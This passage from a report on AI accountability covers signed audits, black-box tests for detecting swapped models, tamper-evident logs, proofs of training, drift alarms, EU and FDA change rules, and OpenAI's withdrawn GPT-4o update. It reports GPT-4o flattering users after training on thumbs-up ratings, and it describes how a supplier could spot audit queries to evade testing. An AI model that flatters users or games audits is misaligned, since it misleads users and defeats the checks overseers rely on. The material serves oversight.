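The same hardware can tie a test result to a model in what is called an attestable audit. The developer loads the model into the protected memory and the auditor loads the test. The chip runs the test, then signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test. The auditor never gets the weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions beforehand. A customer can later ask the live server for its hashes and check whether the model's hash matches the one in the statement. If the test was too small or used the wrong questions, the result is worthless even though it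 is signed.

### Tests through the interface

Proofs and attestation require the supplier's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure hosted models, found only one way for a customer to check what a supplier serves without the supplier's help. This is the equality test of Gao and colleagues, which compares answers from a commercial interface with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

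The test uses a measure of similarity, *k*, which counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If *a* and *a′* are answers from the interface and *b* and *b′* are answers from the trusted copy, the distance between the two sources is

average *k(a, a′)* + average *k(b, b′)* − 2 × average *k(a, b)*.

When both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, so the distance between the sources is close to zero. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4 per cent.

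In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 interfaces at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven failed, meaning that their answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's interfaces failed and all of Together AI's passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and said the company didn't learn of the work before publication. A failure shows only that the answers differ, and the cause could be compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings. But only two of the companies had disclosed any change that would affect answers.

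An honest supplier can fail such a test. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that earlier methods compare a service with one reference configuration, so a legitimate change of settings looks like a different model. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tried a new test on 16 models and found that changing the configuration could cause a rejection even when the model stayed the same.

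*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a supplier is running the model it names, while tolerating honest differences in settings. The test runs an open copy of the named model and calculates the surprisal of each token in the supplier's reply, which is higher for less probable tokens. For each reply, *S* is the total surprisal minus its expected value under the open copy, *V* is the variance of that total, and the score is *z* = *S*/√*V*. The test then adjusts the assumed temperature, which is the setting for randomness, until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. A supplier's settings tend to shift all replies together, so this adjustment removes most of their effect, but a few replies from another model still stand out. The test counts the replies with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest supplier's settings would produce, which in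 the main experiments meant more than 5 to 8 out of 200.

On 26 interfaces that appeared honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. Mei and colleagues then simulated suppliers that secretly answered 10 per cent of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test detected these suppliers at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same conditions, their adapted versions of two older tests, including the one from 2024, detected none. An audit cost under 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

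The test is weakest at detecting the previous release of the same model, which is the most tempting substitute. In one setting it almost never detected the older release, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. The test also raised an alarm in 79 to 99 per cent of audits of a supplier that openly adds its own system prompt. Mei and colleagues leave that supplier out of the honest group. For an accountability forum the alarm is correct, because the system prompt is part of the system, but accusing the supplier of swapping the model would be wrong.

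Resellers appear riskier than official suppliers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models and found their addresses in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 interfaces at three of these services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through the official interface and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The researchers treat a failed check as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof. They also warn that a pass applies only to the period of the test, since a reseller can change models the next day.

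A dishonest supplier can also try to recognise the test, as Volkswagen's cars did. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a supplier could spot unusual audit questions and send only those to the real model. Mei and colleagues use ordinary questions, each asked once, which are harder to pick out.

A bank whose chatbot runs on a closed model can't use most of these tests, because it has no trusted copy to compare with. If it buys through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own interface. If it buys directly, it can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. That may reveal a change, but it can't show whether the model was the advertised one to begin with. To confirm that, the bank needs attestation or a proof from the developer, and the best time to ask for either is before signing the contract.

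## Confirming that the recorded development steps took place

A developer can prove to the bank that every reply came from one particular file of weights, but that proof doesn't show how the developer made the file. The records may state that the developer used only licensed data, considered a simpler design first and ran the final test once. A process check tests whether such statements are true, and how much a forum can verify depends on the kind of claim.

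### Three kinds of claim

The file on the city's benefits model might contain these entries:

- On 3 March, the team trained version 12 on 8,000 past investigations.
- Before choosing a model, the head of benefits compared it with random checks and clearer forms.
- The team used no other training data and tried no other version on the test claims.

A training run leaves traces, such as data files, job logs and saved copies of the model, and one good trace can be enough to show that the run happened. An auditor with the data and the code may also be able to repeat part of the run.

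Comparing alternatives is a judgement. Minutes can show that the head of benefits had a page about clearer forms in front of her, and colleagues may remember discussing it, but neither the minutes nor their memories can show whether she had already made up her mind.

The entry about other data and versions is a claim that nothing else happened, which is the hardest kind to confirm because steps that were never taken leave no trace. Even if every step in the log is recorded correctly, an engineer could have trained thirty more versions on her own laptop. To rule this out, the auditor would have to search everywhere such a run could have taken place.

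A single forgotten results file can disprove a team's claim that it tested no other version, but an official's claim that she weighed her options is almost impossible to disprove.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if somebody rewrites entry 200, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 201. Anyone can find the mismatch by recalculating the hashes in order.

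A person who controls the whole file can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 200 onwards, or by cutting off the end of the log. The city can prevent both by sending the latest hash to the state auditor every evening. Nobody could then change an earlier entry without contradicting a hash the auditor already holds.

Even so, the chain proves only that somebody had written those words by that evening. If an engineer, or an AI agent working for her, records a test that never took place, the chain preserves the false entry. An entry that somebody should have made but didn't also leaves no gap in the chain.

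*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of this kind that covers a language model's whole life. Small programs attached to the team's existing tools record events such as the start of a fine-tuning run, an evaluation or a change to the system prompt. People add their own entries when they approve something, waive a normal control, or formally attest to a fact such as the licence on a dataset. Each manual entry has an owner, a reason and the identifiers of the model, dataset or deployment it concerns. Auditors can then check the chain and retrieve all entries about one model between two dates. A regulator could also require the log to contain an approval before any release.

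In one scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With the audit trail, the bank could look up which version and prompt were live that day and who had approved them, instead of searching through tickets and emails. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the trail shows the sequence of events rather than their cause, so it would not explain why the chatbot gave that advice.

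To show that the idea is feasible, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library. They expect the overhead to be modest but give no measurements, and they tried the design only on invented scenarios. The library is therefore good evidence that a team can add such a log with little work, but weak evidence that the log would help an investigation. It uses a plain hash chain and leaves signatures and outside timestamps to stronger versions, so an administrator could rewrite the file.

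The programs record events automatically, but people type in the judgements, so an approval in the log may still be the formality that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

### Why a second training run doesn't match the first

The obvious way to check a recorded training run is to repeat it and compare the results. They seldom match exactly, because computers round the result of almost every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds up to 1.01.

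*OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a graphics processor combines thousands of partial sums in an order that depends on its design, while an ordinary processor adds the numbers in sequence. Each training step starts from the rounded results of the previous one, so small rounding differences can grow.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how far a repeated training run ends up from the original. They repeated the full training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The distance between the original and the repeat was about 96 per cent of the distance between two models trained independently. When they repeated a single step from a saved copy, the figure was about 0.1 per cent. Restricting the software to deterministic operations reduced the figure for the full run to only 57 per cent.

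A mismatch after repeating the whole training run is therefore not evidence of fraud. An auditor has to repeat short stretches of training and accept small differences in the weights, and a dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that more than one set of weights may fall within it.

Engineers can remove the differences with some extra work. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results on three types of Nvidia processor. They trained at a higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results and shared the rounding decisions with the auditor. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. *OPEN-1B* describes training a language model so that an outsider can check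 any step on common hardware, including Apple's chips. At the largest scale, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. A deterministic run repeats exactly on the same machine and software but may still differ on another kind of chip, so an auditor might need the same kind of chip the developer used.

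### Proof of learning

Repeating all of a large training run would cost as much as the original, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives as one reason why inspectors can't rely on it. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the trainer instead saves the model at intervals and the verifier picks some of the intervals to repeat. Jia and colleagues developed a similar idea into what they call proof of learning:

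1. During training, the trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, and records which data and settings it used between them.
2. The verifier chooses some intervals, preferably those in which the weights changed most.
3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each interval, repeats the steps and compares its result with the next checkpoint.
4. It accepts the log if every difference is within the tolerance.

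Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough in the experiments, and many teams already do that. The amount of computation the verifier needs depends on how many intervals it repeats.

Other researchers later found ways to produce false logs that pass the check and take less computation than real training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making the method withstand such attacks as an unsolved problem. Jia and colleagues also assumed that a cheat is trying to save computation, because they wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove that she had trained it. But a company that wants to hide its data from a regulator might be willing to pay for a second training run.

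*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to scientific work. The scientist publishes the configuration of a run before training and commits to her checkpoints after each pass through the data. A random draw selects the segments that the verifier will repeat only after she has made these commitments. If she fabricated a fraction *s* of the segments and the verifier repeats *k* of them, the chance of catching her is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With 20 checks, this minimum is 88 per cent if she fabricated a tenth of the segments, but only 18 per cent if she fabricated a hundredth.

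SciCheck also compares the statistics of the submitted run with those of a run by the verifier. This comparison couldn't distinguish fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics from honest ones, so the verifier had to repeat segments of the submitted run to catch them. The whole procedure rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs, depending on the model. Because the verifier trains a model too, the procedure takes more computation than one full training run. That would be acceptable for a small model like the city's but not for a leading language model.

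### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to catch a trainer who lies about the training data, even when lying takes more computation than training honestly. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier makes three checks.

The first check confirms that the trainer calculated the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single example would change the starting weights and reshuffle all the data. This prevents the trainer from picking convenient starting weights or designing examples to push the model towards a chosen result.

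The next check uses the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just seen. If *L(d, W)* is the error of a model with weights *W* on example *d*, the measure is

*M(d, W)* = average error on unseen examples − *L(d, W)*.

*M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*. If there is no jump across a whole segment of data, the trainer probably skipped the segment or invented the checkpoint. Choi and colleagues found this jump in a GPT-2 model they trained themselves and in public checkpoints of the Pythia models, most clearly in the largest. Finally, the verifier repeats the training on any suspicious segments.

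The memory check works only on data that the verifier knows about, so it can't reveal data that the trainer left out of the record. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5 per cent of a segment's data. Repeating that segment exposed the addition, but a verifier wouldn't know which segment to repeat. Their run had 18 segments, so a verifier who repeated three at random would have a 1 in 6 chance of including the right one. Large additions also cause a visible jump in the weights, which narrows the search, but modest additions to a few segments can go undetected.

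Choi and colleagues therefore say that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the trainer has to fix the seed before the data exists. Most leading language models are now trained partly this way.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The methods described so far require the trainer to show somebody its data and weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can keep both secret. It commits to them, then proves for each training step that it calculated the predictions, the errors and the new weights correctly.

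Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved training steps for a kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation, in which the original weights stay fixed and the trainer adjusts only some small added matrices. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the step itself. At 249 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take 29 days to prove, not counting the time for the commitments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, at which rate the same run would take two to four days. A laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second.

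Training a whole model is much harder to prove because every weight changes. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider such proofs impractical for large language models, citing an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an old image classifier. Their method instead proves that a committed model achieves a stated score on text the auditor chooses. This is useful evidence about the model's behaviour, but it does not show how the trainer produced the model.

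A valid proof of training also doesn't show what the data is. A company can commit to a file of stolen medical records, label it "licensed data", and still produce a valid proof of every training step.

### Receipts signed by hardware

Chips that can attest to the software they are running could also sign receipts for training. The chip would hash the data, the code and the starting weights, run the training, and sign those hashes together with a hash of the resulting weights. If each run's starting weights have the same hash as the previous run's resulting weights, the receipts link the data to the released model.

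Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, though the forum has to trust the manufacturer. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and warn that insecure chips might need replacing. One open problem is how to establish what a training job did when its developer may have disguised the code. It is also uncertain how much trusted hardware would slow a large training run, because Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for serving a model, and training may use thousands of chips at once.

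The methods have very different costs, and researchers have tried most of them only on small models:

| Method | Largest model tried | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of learning | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters | Storage, plus the intervals the verifier repeats |
| SciCheck | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times one training run |
| Proof of training data | 124 million parameters trained, 1 billion analysed | 1.3% of the training cost for the new checks, plus repeated segments |
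| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters, nearly all of them fixed | About 1,000 times the ordinary step |
| Signed receipts | No established figure for training | Probably far less than a zero-knowledge proof |

For a model like the city's, repeating segments of training is probably the best choice, since it takes little computation and an auditor can see the data under a duty of confidentiality. A developer of a leading model could allow the same check if its training is deterministic and the auditor can use its hardware.

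### Showing that nothing else happened

All these methods cover only the runs that the developer has declared. SciCheck deliberately lets the scientist try whatever she likes before she publishes a configuration, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to verify how she arrived at it. A developer could also train on private data first and present the resulting weights as its starting point. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises this problem for a public trust that supplies training data and wants to confirm that a developer used nothing else. Jia and colleagues suggest testing whether the starting weights look random and, if they don't, asking for a proof of the earlier training too.

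For very large systems, inspectors can check development records against the amount of computation used. Baker and colleagues, writing about agreements between states, distinguish checking declared uses of AI chips from finding undeclared uses. Inspectors could estimate a data centre's total computation from measurements such as its power use and compare it with the declared runs. A developer with 10,000 chips for 90 days has 21.6 million chip-hours available. If its records account for 20.5 million, the other 5 per cent could be breakdowns and idle time, or an unrecorded training run. The inspectors would also need to know that the developer has no hidden data centre.

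Baker and colleagues consider training that runs on thousands of chips for months. A laptop could train the city's model in minutes, so a power meter would not reveal that an extra version had been trained. Claims that nothing else was done are therefore hardest to check for small systems, including many that make decisions about people's money.

A forum can sometimes avoid relying on the claim. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the trainer has to commit to a model before the auditor chooses the test. The state auditor could do the same by keeping the 2,000 test claims sealed until the city has committed to one version. The number of versions the team had discarded would then not affect the result, because the team couldn't have chosen a version by its score on those claims. The auditor can use each set of claims this way only once.

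Undeclared data has no equivalent solution. If a company had no right to use certain records, a good score on a sealed test doesn't make their use lawful.

### Which stages can be checked

The stages leave different kinds of evidence:

| Stage | Usual traces | What a forum can confirm | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Signed statement, minutes, budget | That the text existed by a certain date | Whether anyone took the alternatives seriously |
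| Analysis | Versions of the requirements | When a limit changed, and who signed | Whether the written reasons were the real ones |
| Design | Design document, prototypes | Whether the system follows the design | Whether rejected designs had a fair trial |
| Implementation | Code history, data files, checkpoints | That the declared data and code lead to this model | Other data and other runs |
| Testing | Test cases, outputs, scores | That the model gets the reported score | Earlier attempts on the same test |
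| Maintenance | Release and monitoring logs | Which version the log lists for a given day | Problems that nobody logged |

Testing is the easiest stage to check. An auditor who has the committed model and the test claims can run the test again without repeating any training. Implementation is the next easiest, with the difficulties and gaps described above. Planning and analysis are harder to check because they leave mainly documents, and a team can write a convincing planning statement after the system is finished.

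The city can at least establish the date of its signed requirements by publishing a commitment to them before training begins. A forum has good reason to demand this, although the commitment doesn't show that anyone thought about the 4 per cent limit.

In the city's case, the most important decision came during planning, when the head of benefits rejected clearer forms. An auditor could confirm every training run and test score without learning about that decision. Forums that focus on what they can check best will tend to question engineers about data and training runs, and may never ask managers why they wanted the system.

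### Evidence from drafts, visits and people

For judgements, a forum has to rely on indirect evidence. A document written over several weeks usually leaves behind drafts, comments and emailed questions. One that appears complete a few days before an audit deserves suspicion. Version-control dates are weak evidence on their own, because an author can often set them. A copy that somebody outside the team received at the time is much stronger evidence.

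An auditor can interview the head of benefits, the policy officer and the lead data scientist separately and ask which alternatives they discussed. If they agree on details that aren't in the document, such as who objected and what the forms would have cost, the discussion probably took place. If they only repeat the document's wording, the interviews add little evidence that it did.

On a visit, the auditor can choose a diary entry at random and ask to see the file it describes, or have an engineer repeat a step while she watches. Because she chooses the entry, the team can't just prepare one perfect example in advance. Notified bodies can make such visits under the EU's AI Act, but the city would assess itself, so it needn't expect one.

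Whistleblowers are most useful for checking claims that no unrecorded steps took place, since one person who saw another dataset can disprove the record. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and note that they have plenty of precedents, but find their effect uncertain. That effect depends largely on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. An extra version of the city's model might involve only one person, whereas a secret training run at a large laboratory might involve dozens.

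Regular audits can miss serious violations too. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) describes how Facebook agreed in 2011 to twenty years of outside audits of its privacy programme, in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The audits did not catch the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtaining data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles in 2014.

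The same paper argues that technical checks and legal penalties should make up for each other's weaknesses. It assumes an opponent who will cheat if cheating is profitable but who risks exposure and legal consequences. A check that often fails can still deter such an opponent. Suppose a company would save €1 million by falsifying its training records, and auditors would discover the fraud one time in five. If the company keeps the saving either way, a penalty above €5 million makes the fraud unprofitable on average. If auditors would discover it only one time in fifty, which may be more realistic for a discarded run on a laptop, the penalty would have to exceed €50 million.

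## Keeping the record true after updates and drift

A record can also become false without fraud. Suppose the city releases the retrained version of its benefits model with a signed report that gives an error rate of 3.6 per cent. A year later, the report still describes the test accurately, but that error rate may no longer hold for claimants because the team has changed the model or the claims have changed.

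### How a model gets worse when nobody touches it

Drift is engineers' term for a change in the data or the world that makes earlier test results unreliable. A learned model usually keeps producing plausible scores even when new cases no longer resemble its training data, so drift can go unnoticed. An ordinary program can also fail when its surroundings change, but it often fails visibly, for example by rejecting a file in a new format.

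Drift can change how often each kind of claim arrives, or how likely a given kind is to contain an error. A team can notice a change in the mix of claims within days by comparing new claims with the training data. To notice that a given kind of claim has become more or less likely to contain an error, the team needs to know which claims contained errors. It learns this late and, in the city, mostly for claims the model flagged.

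Suppose the model learned that a high rent often means a typing mistake. Rents then rise across the city, so more claimants report high rents correctly, and the model flags more of them. Nobody has altered the model file, so its hash still matches the one in the testing report and the model passes the identity check.

The model flags 250 claims a quarter, and about 4,750 correct claims arrive in the same period. A slow decline might look like this:

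| Quarter | Wrongful flags | Share of correct claims wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 170 | 3.6% |
| Second | 182 | 3.8% |
| Third | 194 | 4.1% |
| Fourth | 206 | 4.3% |
| Whole year | 752 | 4.0% (3.96%) |

The city accepts up to 760 wrongful flags a year, so a yearly review would record a pass even though the model was over the limit for the second half of the year. The maintenance plan's trigger of 792 wrongful flags in a year would also come late. If the model kept declining until it did no better than chance, the count wouldn't reach 792 until about November of the second year.

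### Setting a drift alarm

The service manager could instead set an alarm on the quarterly count. If the model still performed as it did at release, the count would reach 185 or more by chance in about one quarter in forty. With the alarm at 185, she would learn of the decline after the third quarter, about a year earlier than with the old trigger. An alarm at 180 would go off after the second quarter, but it would also give a false alarm in about one quarter in ten.

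The city should recalculate the gap between language groups every quarter using flags from the previous twelve months, because one quarter's flags measure it only to within about 1.3 percentage points, while twelve months' flags measure it to within 0.7. The city can also track average rents, which requires no investigations, but a rise in rents shows only that the model might be getting worse.

An alarm is a reason to look for the cause before considering retraining. The data engineer first checks whether a form or a data field has changed. The tester from the audit office then asks a second investigator to re-examine 40 of the quarter's files without seeing the first result, to check whether investigators have become more lenient. The plan also has to specify what happens if the manager suspends the model, because choosing 250 claims at random instead would include about 237 correct ones.

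Few rules are this detailed. Buscemi and colleagues include drift detection in their list of checks for the EU's AI Act, but the check only confirms that a team monitors its data for changes and evaluates the system under them. It doesn't specify how large a decline should set off an alarm.

### Why retraining affects more than the fault

If rents are the cause, the obvious repair is to retrain the model on recent claims. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, warns that changing one input can alter how much weight a learned model gives to all the others, and Raji and colleagues repeat this warning. Sculley and colleagues summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applied it to settings and data selection as well as inputs.

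In the city, large families tend to pay high rents. A model that learns to rely less on rent may therefore rely more on family size and start flagging large families whose claims have nothing wrong with them. The change also affects other claims because the number of flags is fixed. If 60 high-rent claims drop off the list, 60 others take their place.

Sculley and colleagues' principle that "changing anything changes everything" comes from engineering experience rather than measurement, and it is an exaggeration, since many changes leave most outputs as they were. But D'Amour and colleagues later found that changing only the random seed could produce models that scored about the same on the standard test but differed on others. A team that retrains a model to fix one fault should therefore repeat the tests for everything else.

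### When a changed system counts as a new one

For a tester, every retrained model is a new system, because earlier test results apply only to the old parameters. A law that treated retrained models the same way would require a full assessment after every small correction, which would give providers a reason to delay repairs.

The AI Act sets a higher threshold, called substantial modification. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a change after release is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. A system that keeps learning after release doesn't count as new each time it adapts if the provider determined the changes beforehand and assessed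 them.

The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, whereas the article requires an actual effect. The article is the binding text, but a provider can't know whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the changed system. Retraining the model on newer claims would not be a substantial modification if the city had planned it in its original file. Using the score to stop payments would be one, because it changes the system's purpose. Even then, the city would carry out the new assessment itself.

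Drift falls outside this definition because nobody has modified the system. The Act covers it through post-market monitoring under Article 72, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to judge whether the system still complies. Once the high-risk rules apply, an official could therefore ask the city for its quarterly counts, but the city would still choose its own alarm level.

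General-purpose models have no single purpose to compare with, so it is harder to decide when a modified version counts as a new model. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, discusses comparing the original and modified models directly, by their capabilities or their answers to the same questions, and using indirect measures taken from the modification process. Comparing individual answers seems the better guide for accountability, because two models with equal scores can make errors that affect different people.

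### Plans for change that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the maker carries them out. Congress wrote this arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new application.

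The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA kept in the current version of August 2025:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often to expect it. It also specifies whether software will make the change automatically and whether every site will get the same version.
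- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks, and it can name drift as a trigger for retraining.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, its effect on the other changes, and the effect of all of them together.

The protocol must cover the specifications that a change might disturb as well as the ones it is meant to improve. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Otherwise, if a maker allowed each update to be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, five updates could add a full percentage point of error without failing a test. When a change fails its test and the plan is at fault, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out.

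The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from the plan, its device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized. Plans must also stay within the device's intended use. In an FDA example reported by Healthcare Dive, the maker of a monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable would need a new application before claiming that the monitor predicts instability.

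One authorised device uses ultrasound images to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes the device's update plan, which the agency authorised in February 2023. The maker, Caption Health, may train the software on more data, add new ultrasound views, optimise the code and make it faster. Each new version's estimates must differ from experts' by less than 9.2 percentage points on average, with large errors given extra weight.

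The plan also limits how often Caption Health can reuse a test set for the same purpose and requires a minimum share of new test data, but the published summary omits both numbers. Both rules make it harder for a version to pass by luck. Caption Health locks each version before release, supplies a single version throughout the United States, and keeps asking customers to upgrade until they do.

A later version could be nearly a fifth worse than the original and still meet the published criterion. In the original test, on 186 patients' scans, the difference from the experts was 7.21 points, and a later version could pass with a difference of 8.5. The full plan may contain a stricter comparison, but a hospital that reads only the summary can't tell whether it does.

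In June 2026, the FDA codified the rules for devices that use machine learning to take measurements from radiology images. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) requires makers to document planned changes and their tests, assess the risks, and give users a version history with a summary of current performance. A doctor who questions an old measurement can then find out what has changed since.

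American and European law both allow for changes that the maker planned. The main difference for a system like the city's is that the city would approve its own plan, whereas FDA reviewers examine the planned changes and their pass marks before the maker can put the changes into use.

### A change plan for the city

The city can still borrow the FDA's method by deciding in advance which changes it allows, what test each one needs, and who approves it:

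| Change | Required first | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain on newer claims with the same inputs | Both tests described below | Service manager, after the tester has signed a pass |
| Add or remove an input | The same tests, a new entry in the design document, and a check on the language gap | Policy officer |
| Change the 4 per cent limit or the use of the score | A new round of planning and analysis | Head of benefits |

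The lead data scientist can propose retraining and carry it out, but she can't approve her own work.

In the first test, the tester runs the original model, the current one and the new one on the 2,000 random claims from before release, and lists every claim on which they disagree. The plan allows the tester to use these claims this way at most three times. The claims predate the rise in rents, so a pass shows only that the new version still handles the old cases.

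The second test uses current claims. For one quarter, the city divides incoming claims at random between the current model and the new one, and each flags 125. Investigators don't know which model flagged a claim. If 103 of the current model's flags are wrong and 85 of the new one's are, the difference of 18 is larger than the 13 or so that chance would normally explain. The test requires no extra investigations, but it delays the repair by three months, so the manager may have to reduce the number of flags in the meantime.

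### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company tested the update and decided to release it.

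OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could encourage flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest criticism 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while the user-rating signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest criticism scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.70 against 0.60.

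The update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It had tested the combined model as well, in four ways:

| Review | What it covered | What OpenAI reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
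| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure mentioned |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

None of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The expert testers didn't name it, and some were more worried about tone and style. A list of untested requirements, like the one in the template of Hutchinson and colleagues, would have shown the gap. An FDA-style assessment of the combined changes would have helped only if someone had thought to include sycophancy.

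OpenAI then released the update despite its testers' unease because the signals from users were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The users' approval was weak evidence that the testers were wrong, since people may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them.

The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a brief fault could reach many people. The quick recovery depended on OpenAI having kept a working copy of the earlier version.

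Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. It committed to blocking a release over problems with, for example, deception or personality, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trial looks good. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early. The company admitted that it hadn't announced this update in advance and that its release notes contained too little about the changes. It promised to explain even subtle updates and their known limitations.

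These commitments address the faults OpenAI described, but OpenAI wrote both accounts itself. It gives no figures in them for how much more the model flattered people or how many testers had doubts, and it attributes the decision to release the model only to "we".

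## Who answers when a stage fails

When a company writes "we decided", a forum can question the company but doesn't know which person to ask. Fuller records don't always solve this problem. Nobody held any individual responsible for the crash of the first Ariane 5 rocket, even though its developers documented their work well. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) credits the programme with "completeness and traceability of documents", and the investigators needed only about five weeks to explain the crash.

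### How Ariane 5 failed

Two identical units, one active and one backup, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Both ran nearly the same software as the units on the older Ariane 4. This software included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

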